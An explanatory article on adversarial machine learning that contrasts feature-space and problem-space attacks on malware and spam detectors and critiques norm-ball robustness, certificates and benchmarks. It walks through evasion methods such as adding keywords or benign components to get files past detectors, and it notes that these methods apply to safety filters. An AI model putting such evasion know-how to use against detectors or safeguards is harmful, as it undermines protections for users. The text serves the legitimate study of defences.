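# Feature-space and problem-space threat models: why norm-ball robustness misdescribes real attackers

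## How attacks on classifiers are described

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate email, malicious and harmless files, or photographs of cats and dogs. Most modern classifiers learn their rule from labelled examples instead of having a programmer write it. This works well when new inputs resemble the examples, but less well when somebody profits from a wrong answer, because a spammer or a malware author can study the classifier, or guess how it works, and keep changing what they send until it gets through. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them, and it now covers systems ranging from spam filters to the safeguards on language models.

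Any claim that a classifier is robust depends on assumptions about the attacker, and researchers describe attackers in two ways. Some describe changes to the object the attacker handles, such as a program, a PDF or an email. Others describe changes to the list of numbers that the classifier computes from that object. The two descriptions nearly coincide in image recognition but differ in malware detection, where a defence that holds against one attacker may do little against the other.

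### From a file to a verdict

A learned classifier works on numbers, so some earlier step has to turn the object into numbers. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write it like this. An object $z$ belongs to a problem space $\mathcal{Z}$, for instance the set of all possible Android apps. A feature map $\varphi$ takes each object to a vector $x = \varphi(z)$ of $n$ numbers, and these vectors make up the feature space $\mathcal{X}$. The classifier computes a score from the vector. With only two categories, the rest is a comparison with a threshold $\tau$:

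$$\text{flag } z \text{ if } h(\varphi(z)) \geq \tau$$

where $h$ is the function that computes the score.

There is no single natural choice of $\varphi$ for programs. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, list a dozen kinds of feature that Windows malware detectors compute. The detector reads static features, such as byte sequences, readable strings and header fields, from the file without running it. To get dynamic features, such as which files or registry entries the program changes, it has to run the program in an isolated environment. Static features take little computation to extract, and *More Is Never Less* (2026), which studies Android malware, still counts them as a key first line of defence.

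The threshold is more a policy choice than a fact about the data. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied filters that essentially add up one weight per word (or other feature) and compare the sum to a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail. Designers of malware detectors often set the threshold conservatively, accepting more missed malware, because most files are harmless and even a small rate of false alarms produces a great many of them, as *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains. Such caution can make a classifier easier to fool, as Lowd and Meek found when they tested filters that wrongly blocked 5% of legitimate mail instead of 10%.

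### A toy detector and its two attackers

A made-up detector with three features is enough to show the difference between the two kinds of attacker. Feature $x_1$ counts suspicious calls, which are requests to the operating system that malware often makes. Feature $x_2$ counts ordinary components, the sort of parts that harmless software contains. Feature $x_3$ is 1 if the file includes a launcher, a piece of code that starts the program, and 0 if it does not. The score is

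$$s(x) = 2x_1 - 0.5x_2 + x_3$$

and the detector flags a file at 3 or more. A malicious file with two suspicious calls, one ordinary component and a launcher has the vector (2, 1, 1). It scores 4 − 0.5 + 1 = 4.5, so the detector flags it.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input after training so that the classifier mislabels it. (Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning.) Here the attacker has to lower the score by more than 1.5.

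Suppose first that the attacker can edit the three numbers directly. Lowering $x_1$ from 2 to 1 is enough by itself, and gives a score of 2.5. If fractions are allowed, lowering it to 1.2 is also enough, and gives a score of 2.9.

Now suppose the attacker can edit only the file. A file can't contain 1.2 suspicious calls, so the second of those vectors doesn't correspond to any file. The first, (1, 1, 1), corresponds to working malware only if the program can do its job with one call fewer, and we can't tell that from the formula. Adding ordinary components looks much easier. Adding three brings the score to exactly 3, which the detector still flags, and a fourth gives (2, 5, 1) and a score of 2.5. Adding four components changes the vector more than removing one call does, but it is probably the smaller change for someone editing the file.

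The literature calls the first attacker's method a feature-space attack and the second's a problem-space attack. *PhantomCall* (2026), which concerns Windows executables, defines a feature-space attack as one that changes the vector and may not produce a valid executable, and a problem-space attack as one that modifies the executable itself and keeps it runnable.

Real detectors have looked much like the toy one. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that judged PDF files by counting keywords. Removing an embedded object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but inserting one is easy because the format lets an author append a new version to the old. They therefore let the attacker increase the keyword counts but not decrease them. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear classifier,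 which scores files by a weighted sum as the toy detector does, could almost always evade it by adding as few as 5 to 10 keywords. The attacker could easily build a file to match the desired feature vector in this case, but Biggio and colleagues warned that this would be harder with more complex feature maps.

*DeepTrust* (2025) describes an Android malware competition with separate tracks for feature-space and problem-space attacks. In the feature-space track, the attacker altered up to 100 entries in a vector drawn from about 1.46 million yes-or-no features. In the problem-space track, the attacker knew neither the model nor its features and modified the app files while keeping the apps working.

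### Why images hide the difference

An image classifier usually takes pixel values as its input. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) defines its classifier as a function from vectors of pixel values to labels. Anyone who changes some of those values within the permitted range already has an image that they can save and send. The vector and the image are the same array of numbers, so an attack on one is an attack on the other.

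Pierazzi and colleagues point out that the feature map for software is typically neither invertible nor differentiable. Because the map is not invertible, there is no general way to convert a vector back into a file. Many files may share one vector, and some vectors match no file. Because the map is not differentiable, the attacker can't follow a gradient from the classifier's score back to the code. A gradient is the list of slopes that shows how to adjust each input number to change the score fastest. It may still exist for the feature vector, but it doesn't directly show how to edit the program. *REPLICANT* (2026) uses the field's usual name for this difficulty, the inverse mapping problem, and attributes it to feature extraction that discards information about the program.

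Ling and colleagues conclude that gradient attacks on malware features produce "adversarial PE features" (PE is the Windows executable format), which need not correspond to any adversarial malware. Even if an attacker manages to build a file from the altered vector, the detector may still catch it.

Spam falls in between. Most of a spam filter's features are words, and an attacker can switch one on by typing the word into the message, but the message still has to sell something. Attackers also lose direct control over an image's pixels when the image comes from a camera. Someone who wants a car to misread a road sign has to alter the sign, and the pixels also depend on the viewing angle and the light.

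### The parts of a threat model

Researchers judge a defence against a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, begin with the attacker's goal, which may be to get past a system without disrupting its normal operation, to make it useless for its legitimate users, or to extract private information from it. Evasion serves the first goal. When a classifier has many categories, it also matters whether the attacker needs one particular wrong answer or will accept any.

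An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the features, the training data and the trained model, to black-box, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge at all, because an attacker has to know at least roughly what kind of features the classifier uses. For example, adding code that never runs won't fool a detector that judges programs by how they behave when they run. Lowd and Meek's spam experiments show how much knowledge can help. A spammer who got no feedback from the filter and chose words using public word lists had to add up to 150 words to get half of the blocked spam through. Being able to send test messages to the filter reduced this to 30.

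The toy detector's two attackers differ in the actions they are permitted. Biggio and Roli represent these actions as a set of possible modifications to the initial sample. For images, the set is often defined by a limit on the distance between the original and modified pixels. For malware, every modification must preserve the intrusive function. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, add that a threat model should include where the initial sample comes from. An attacker might be given a random sample, choose one, or build the input from scratch.

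Threat models also differ in whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of its output and train on them. If the defender commits first, the classifier has to withstand any attack designed later, including adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Defending is much harder in the second case, and Gilmer and colleagues attribute some of the confusion over published defences to papers that never specified which case they assumed.

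In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) worked through one sequence of moves in detail. The designer first builds a spam filter as if no adversary existed. Each feature the spammer changes has a cost, so the spammer finds the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through, and makes them only if they cost less than the delivery is worth. The designer then builds a new filter that anticipates those changes. Assigning costs to features is a fair approximation for words, but it would be odd for a program, where one edit can change several features together.

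### Measured robustness and certificates

Researchers usually measure a classifier's robustness by attacking it and counting the failures. Biggio and Roli recommend doing this at increasing attack strengths and plotting the results as a curve, since which of two classifiers is more robust can change as the attack gets stronger. But the count also depends on how good the attack is.

In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy for evading PDF malware detection succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files against one nonlinear classifier, and they guessed that its nonlinearity protected it. Biggio and Roli recount that a gradient-based attack then evaded classifiers of that kind, and that Šrndić and Laskov themselves went on to use it against PDF detectors. In experiments by Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first seemed far safer from the gradient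 attack than the other classifiers, because their score was almost flat over large regions and the search stopped after a few steps. The search made progress again once the attack also pulled each file's features towards those of known harmless files, which showed that the first results had overstated the networks' robustness.

The same thing has happened on a larger scale in work on images. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. When an attack fails to find the worst case, the classifier looks more robust than it is.

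A certificate is a proof that a model's decision stays the same for every input in a stated set, which removes the need to search that set for attacks. For the toy detector, the proof is short. Suppose the set contains every vector made by adding at most three ordinary components to the file at (2, 1, 1). Each added component lowers the score by 0.5, so no vector in the set scores below 3, and the detector flags them all. The proof does not cover a fourth component, which is enough to evade the detector. In most published certificates the set is a norm ball, meaning all vectors within a fixed distance of the original.

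Few defenses yet come with proofs of any kind. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes many advances in defending machine learning as empirical, meaning that people adopted them because they appear to work, and new attacks may defeat them.

### Two literatures

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004 and complain that many papers date it a decade too late. By 2004, spammers were already adding legitimate-looking words to their messages and using punctuation to break up words that suggested spam. Dalvi and colleagues modeled the contest between spammers and filters as a formal game, and Lowd and Meek measured how many added words it took to get spam past a filter. Research on evading malware detectors developed over the same period.

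The later starting date comes from image recognition. Szegedy and colleagues were studying what neural networks learn, not security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label, and they found one that was hard to see for every network and sample they studied. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". Biggio and colleagues had developed a similar gradient method in the same year by asking how a criminal would get past a detector.

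Because of their different origins, the two groups optimised different things. Someone probing a network's stability wants the smallest change that flips the label. A criminal gains little from a file that only just passes, because the defender can catch it by shifting the threshold slightly. In the toy example, (2, 5, 1) scores 2.5 and fails as soon as the threshold drops to 2.5. Adding two more ordinary components lowers the score to 1.5, so the file would still pass at that threshold. For this reason, Biggio and Roli call the belief that adversarial examples should be minimal the field's main misconception about evasion.

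The image researchers' definition was the one that spread. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described adversarial examples as inputs with small, deliberately worst-case perturbations, and a large body of work on defences studied small perturbations. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, observed that most of this work had developed without close connections to the older research on spam and malware. They preferred to define an adversarial example more broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to make the model err, even if the attacker greatly altered an existing input or made a new one from scratch.

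## What a norm-ball guarantee says

A norm ball contains different vectors depending on how one measures distance from the original, and four measures are common. Let $\delta$ be the list of differences between the altered vector and the original.

- $L_0$ counts the entries that changed, however large the changes. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the literature treats it as one.)
- $L_1$ adds up the sizes of the changes.
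- $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- $L_\infty$ is the size of the largest single change.

Suppose the toy detector's attacker removes one suspicious call and adds two ordinary components, so that $\delta = (-1, 2, 0)$. The change has size 2 in $L_0$, 3 in $L_1$, $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ in $L_2$, and 2 in $L_\infty$.

For images, the norm determines whether the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or only small changes to many. Researchers usually scale pixel values from 0 to 1, and an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 then lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An $L_2$ limit lets the attacker choose how to spread the change. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an $L_2$ distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255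 steps, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand pixels by 8.

### Robust accuracy

A classifier $f$ is $\varepsilon$-robust at an input $x$ if it gives every vector within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ the same label as $x$. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, turn this into a score for the whole classifier:

$$\text{Acc}(f, \varepsilon) = P\{f(X) = Y \text{ and } f \text{ is } \varepsilon\text{-robust at } X\}$$

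where $X$ is a random input and $Y$ its correct label. At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is ordinary accuracy.

The formula requires a correct answer as well as a stable one because a certificate proves only stability. If a detector confidently classifies a malicious file as harmless, a certificate may prove that it will classify everything nearby the same way. Being robust is also different from being provably robust. Brau and colleagues point out that a network may be very hard to fool but offer no way to prove it, while a linear classifier always allows a proof but may have a tiny radius.

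Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network. Deciding whether an ordinary neural network is robust at a single point is NP-complete, so every known exact method can become impractically slow as the network grows. Researchers instead bound robust accuracy from both sides. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. The fraction of test inputs that are correctly classified and have a certificate of at least $\varepsilon$ is a lower bound, called certified robust accuracy.

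### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked examples so that it learns to classify them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

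Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss $L$ is large when the model gets the label $y$ wrong. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches $S$ for the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to keep the loss small under that change. If the loss is small for every change in $S$, no permitted attack works.

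We can solve the inner problem for the toy detector by hand. With an $L_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$, the attacker does best by lowering $x_1$ and $x_3$ and raising $x_2$, each by the full $\varepsilon$. The score falls by $2\varepsilon + 0.5\varepsilon + \varepsilon = 3.5\varepsilon$, so any limit above 1.5/3.5, about 0.43, lets the attacker evade detection.

A neural network has no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent. The attack repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moving the result back into the ball if it falls outside. They restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do no better, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist. This is a good reason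 to trust the method, but it doesn't prove that the search finds the true maximum. Training may therefore minimise a loss smaller than the worst case, and the finished model comes without a certificate.

### The toy detector's certificate

For a linear classifier, the certified $L_2$ radius is just the distance to the decision boundary, which is the score's margin over the threshold divided by the length of the weight vector. The malicious file at (2, 1, 1) scores 4.5 against a threshold of 3, so

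$$R = \frac{4.5 - 3}{\sqrt{2^2 + 0.5^2 + 1^2}} = \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{5.25}} \approx 0.65$$

No change smaller than the certified radius can get the file past the detector. The proof is correct but worthless for this file, because the radius is less than 1 and every feature changes in whole units. The nearest vector that any other file could have is at distance 1, so the certified ball contains no altered file.

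A bigger ball doesn't help, because any ball large enough to contain another whole-number vector also contains (1, 1, 1), which scores 2.5 and evades the detector. So no $L_2$ ball around this file both contains an altered file and allows a proof. The earlier certificate for up to three added components can cover vectors at distance 3 because it restricts the direction of the change as well as its size.

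Pixel values are also discrete, but the steps between them are small compared with the ball. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 numbers. Within an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255, each number can take at least nine values, so the ball contains at least $9^{3072}$ images that an attacker could save and send.

### Certificates for neural networks

The $\sqrt{5.25}$ in the toy calculation, about 2.29, is the fastest rate at which the score can change as the vector moves. Such a bound is called a Lipschitz constant, $L$. For a network with several categories, Brau and colleagues give the $L_2$ certificate as the gap between the two highest scores divided by $L\sqrt{2}$. The Lipschitz constant of an ordinary trained network is unknown, and the easy estimate (multiplying together the constants of the layers) is usually so large that the certificate shrinks to almost nothing. Designers therefore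 build each layer so that its constant is at most 1, and train the network to keep the gap between scores wide. Computing the certificate then takes no more computation than running the network once.

Randomized smoothing needs no special architecture. It wraps an existing classifier $f$, the base classifier, in a vote:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$.
2. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of each copy.
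3. Run $f$ on all the copies and return the most common label. This vote is the smoothed classifier.
4. Estimate a lower bound $p$ on the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy the winning label. If $p$ exceeds one half, the certified $L_2$ radius is

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

A share $p$ of a normal distribution lies below the point $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, measured in standard deviations from the mean. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16.

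The proof relies on overlap. When an attacker moves the input by $\delta$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that the base classifier that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move. Its winning share falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. In the example, a move of length 1 lowers the share from 99% to at worst 63%, and the share stays above 50% for any move shorter than 1.16. Smoothing the toy detector at the same noise level gives $p \approx 0.905$ and a radius of 0.65, the same as before, because the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary for linear classifiers.

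The guarantee is statistical and applies to the vote, not the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to estimate $p$, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per photograph. Even if the base classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the certified radius can't be much larger than $4\sigma$. More noise allows larger radii but makes the image harder to recognise.

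A detector can use a threshold other than a majority vote. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers a safety filter that flags an input when more than a share $\tau$ of the noisy copies look unsafe. The radius for a flagged input becomes $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau))$. Lowering $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the example's radius from 1.16 to 1.80, but the filter also flags more harmless inputs.

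Cohen and colleagues proved that if we know only how the base classifier votes under Gaussian noise, the set of changes we can certify is exactly an $L_2$ ball. The shape comes from the choice of noise, not from studying what attackers do. Other kinds of noise, such as deleting bytes or replacing words, give guarantees over other sets.

### Where the results stand

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. A 2024 work by Amini and colleagues produced the most robust model on each of the four tracks.

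| Images | Ball | Leader's accuracy under attack | Leader's ordinary accuracy | Best undefended model's ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

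In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack, so the field has gained about 29 points. Progress at the top seems to have slowed. Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 on the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for CIFAR-10 in the $L_\infty$ ball, just short of the leader, with a higher ordinary accuracy of 95.76%. An attacker who can shift each pixel by only about 3% of its range still fools the best model on about one image in four. The recent figures are upper bounds on robustness, since AutoAttack may miss attacks that would succeed.

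The loss of ordinary accuracy matters when deciding whether to use a defended model. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) suggests asking what share of inputs would have to be attacks before the defended model makes fewer mistakes overall than an undefended one. Assuming the best undefended model gets every attacked input wrong, the break-even point calculated from the table is about 7% of inputs for CIFAR-10 in the $L_\infty$ ball and 16% for ImageNet. A better attack on the defended model would raise both numbers.

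Certified accuracies are harder to compare, because different methods report different radii. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. Smoothing and Lipschitz networks still lead for $L_2$, and converting smoothing's $L_2$ guarantees also gives leading results for $L_\infty$, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). But to cover an $L_\infty$ ball, the $L_2$ radius has to be larger by a factor of the square root of the number of entries, which is about 388 for a 224-by-224 colour image. Covering the leaderboard's ImageNet ball this way would take an $L_2$ radius of about 6.1, about twice the radius at which the 2019 classifier was certified correct on only 12% of images.

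Lipschitz networks used to do badly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes a design that keeps improving as it grows to a billion parameters, and reports tests at radii of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 1. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are harder to certify because their standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

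### The case for the norm ball

Goodfellow defends the norm ball as a toy game that makes altered images easy to label. To score a classifier on an altered image, a researcher needs to know the correct label. Asking people to label every attack image is slow and expensive, but if the altered image is close enough to one that already has a label, the researcher can copy that label. On this view, the ball should be as large as possible while the original's label is still correct for every image in it, whether or not a person would notice the change.

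This gives a way to choose between norms. Goodfellow added random noise to every pixel of a handwritten 4 and compared the noisy image's distance from the original with the distance between the closest pairs of images showing different digits. The comparison left out 1s, many of which look like 7s.

| Norm | A 4 and the same 4 with noise | Closest pair of different digits |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 784 | 63 |
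| $L_1$ | 116.0 | 19.9 |
| $L_2$ | 4.8 | 2.83 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.3 | 0.76 |

Only under $L_\infty$ is the noisy 4 closer to the original than any two different digits are to each other. An $L_2$ ball wide enough to include this noise would, around some images, also include a different digit. The result is specific to this kind of noise, and Goodfellow notes that $L_0$ and $L_1$ can do better in other examples. For malware, the same reasoning suggests replacing norms with the set of code changes that preserve the program's function.

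The game also has rules that different laboratories can share. It gives them a number to report, the set of allowed changes is small enough to prove things about, and an attacker who breaks a defence can show the image that broke it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on language models suffers because nobody has found a comparably narrow task on which to compare attacks and defences. They also consider norm-ball robustness largely unsolved, which strengthens the case for studying it. If researchers can't secure a classifier against an attacker this restricted, they have little reason to expect success against a less restricted one who can make all the same changes.

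A classifier's failure inside the norm ball is informative even if no attacker exists. If two images deserve the same label and the classifier labels them differently, at least one label is wrong, and the classifier hasn't learned quite the category that people have in mind.

Methods good enough to win the toy game have not worked outside it, although that was the larger hope. Goodfellow reports that the best results came from training directly on the measure, and that the gains did not extend beyond the ball. The digit classifier built by Mądry and colleagues withstood months of public attacks within its $L_\infty$ ball, but an attack using the $L_1$ ball broke it. Gilmer and colleagues fooled the same classifier by drawing a straight line at a random angle across each digit, which leaves the digit readable. They typically needed only six tries.

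### When the condition is necessary

Rando and colleagues describe robustness in a norm ball as a necessary but not a sufficient condition for robustness. The straight lines show that it is not sufficient. It is necessary only if the attacker can produce the vectors in the ball and all of them should have the same label as the original.

Images sent as files easily meet the first assumption. Whether they meet the second depends on the radius. The closest pair of different digits in $L_2$ was a 4 and a 9, at distance 2.83. A classifier that is robust in a ball of radius 3 around that 4 must give the 9 the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. A good classifier should therefore fail the test at that radius.

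With programs, the first assumption is the problem. Suppose the toy malware needs both its suspicious calls and its launcher, and the attacker can add at most three ordinary components before the file becomes too large to deliver. Every file this attacker can build scores at least 3, so the detector catches all of them. Yet the detector's certified $L_2$ radius is only 0.65, and the vector (1.2, 1, 1), just outside that radius, gets past it. The defender would learn nothing about this attacker from the detector failing a test at radius 1, and retraining it to pass might reduce accuracy on real files without improving security.

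The PDF detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked fall somewhere between the two cases. Keywords were easier to add than to remove, so a failure found by raising whole-number counts usually corresponded to a file that someone could build, while one that depended on lowering a count might not. A failure in the ball gives the attacker a working evasion if it also lies in the attacker's reachable set, meaning all the objects the attacker can produce while keeping what the attack needs. The attacker can't use failures elsewhere in the ball, though they may still be worth studying for what they reveal about the model.

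## Whether attackers need to stay close to an original

In image recognition, the security argument for a norm-ball guarantee treats the ball as a stand-in for the attacker's reachable set. The attacker takes a photograph, alters it so slightly that nobody notices, and sends it to the classifier. The ball describes this attacker well only if four premises hold:

1. The attacker has to work from a given starting point, such as a random photograph.
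2. The altered input has to resemble that starting point.
3. A change with a small norm leaves the content the same.
4. A change that leaves the content the same has a small norm.

If small changes can alter an input's content, a classifier that is robust within the norm ball must get some inputs wrong. Its guarantee also doesn't cover any large changes that preserve the content, which attackers could use. Gilmer and colleagues found that nearly every defence paper they surveyed used a random starting point and an $L_p$ limit, and that few discussed a real attacker at any length.

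### What attackers may change

Gilmer and colleagues describe five action spaces, meaning rules for what an attacker may submit.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
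| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems real to a person | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The pirate's viewers will put up with a cropped picture or one filmed off a television screen. A spammer may have no original at all, since some spam images are made from scratch to get past filters. The phone thief can show the camera anything. Even in the voice assistant example, the attacker has a reason to disguise the command only if the device does not confirm it aloud and someone who would notice a strange sound is in the room.

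Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes indistinguishable from the original, and could not find a convincing one. Subtle changes often help an attacker deny the attack or keep it working for longer. But an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can make a visible one, or start from a different input.

The standard example in the literature was a stop sign altered slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. Somebody who wants cars to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because wind also knocks them down. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can buy a clear spray meant to overexpose photographs of the licence plate, which would also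 stop a human reviewer from reading it. A cheque altered to fool only the bank's machine may be less useful to a forger than an ordinary forgery, because a teller who compares the photograph with the transaction will see the mismatch.

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reached a similar view after examining deployed systems with millions of users. They concluded that most relevant attackers can't make small changes to a model's inputs, and aren't limited to small changes either. If a cloud service accepts uploaded images, the attacker controls every pixel and can send a different picture. If the image comes from a camera, the attacker usually has to put something in front of the lens.

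### Where the attacker starts

Robust accuracy is an average over random starting points, so it is a poor measure of security against an attacker who can choose the starting point. Cohen and colleagues certified an ImageNet classifier as correct on 49% of test images at radius 0.5, but an attacker who can choose the photograph will choose one from the other 51%, which have no such guarantee.

Sometimes an attacker can simply submit ordinary, unaltered inputs and wait for a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 model for the $L_\infty$ ball gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong, while the best undefended model gets 0.5% wrong. The attacker would therefore need about 16 tries on average against the defended model and 200 against the undefended one. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, fooled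 it with a dachshund in a hot-dog costume and with a granola bar. Goodfellow points out that an attacker who has found one mistake can send the same input every time.

Gilmer and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that a defence which lowers ordinary accuracy makes a system less secure. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in the same paper. He argues that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models. A simple gradient attack searches a tiny part of the input space, yet it finds an error in most undefended models. This is a good objection if the attacker has the model or can build a similar one. The ordinary error rate still matters a great deal if the attacker knows no machine learning and can only submit pictures.

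Certificates face a further difficulty because a deployed classifier doesn't have access to the starting point. It computes the certificate around the input it receives, which somebody may already have altered. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that an attacked input can receive a certificate too. With the toy detector, adding six ordinary components to the malicious file gives (2, 7, 1), which scores 1.5. That is as far below the threshold as the original file was above it, so the altered file gets the same certified $L_2$ radius of 0.65, but for the label "harmless".

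The certificate is still useful if the defender knows that no attacker can move an input farther than the certified radius. The original would then have received the same label as the altered version, so the alteration achieved nothing. But this again assumes that attackers stay close to an original. Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none. They answer that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

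### Norms and what people see

Suppose an attacker does have to preserve the content of a given image. A norm ball would still be a poor description of the permitted changes, as a very simple example shows. Take a greyscale image 224 pixels high and 224 wide, with the left half black (0) and the right half white (1). Shift the edge between them one pixel to the right. One column of 224 pixels changes from 1 to 0, so

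$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{224 \times 1^2} \approx 15, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = 1$$

Hardly anyone would notice the shift, but its $L_\infty$ distance is about 32 times the customary limit of 8/255, and its $L_2$ distance is five times the largest radius in the certified results by Cohen and colleagues. In a colour image, the $L_2$ distance rises to $\sqrt{672}$, about 26, because each pixel has three numbers.

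Enlarging the ball doesn't solve the problem. An $L_\infty$ ball of radius 1 contains every possible image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a change of $L_2$ size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. An $L_2$ ball around the goldfinch photograph with a radius large enough to include the one-pixel shift in colour would also include the pineapple.

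Tramèr and colleagues call the altered goldfinch picture an invariance adversarial example if the classifier still answers "goldfinch" even though the correct label has changed. In the usual kind of adversarial example, the classifier's answer changes but the correct label does not.

They tested this on handwritten digits, the one image task where classifiers had become robust in fairly large balls. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled the results. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

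Within the $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of its images, and the person with the editor succeeded on 88%. When the limit was on how many pixels could change, the program succeeded on 55% and changed an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels.

One of the classifiers they tested had a proven accuracy of at least 87% for any change within that $L_\infty$ ball. It gave the original label to 96% of the program's 100 images, which is consistent with the proof. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of those images and 12% of the images altered by hand. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the label never changes inside the ball, and for these images the label did change.

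Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. Among the program's successful images at radius 0.3, an undefended network matched people's labels on 33%, and the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for that radius matched them on none. Even training at radii below 0.1 left networks more vulnerable to these images than an undefended one. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to datasets that are too tidy. The digits are centred and cleaned up, so a classifier can score well by relying on crude cues that survive large changes, such as the number of bright pixels. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

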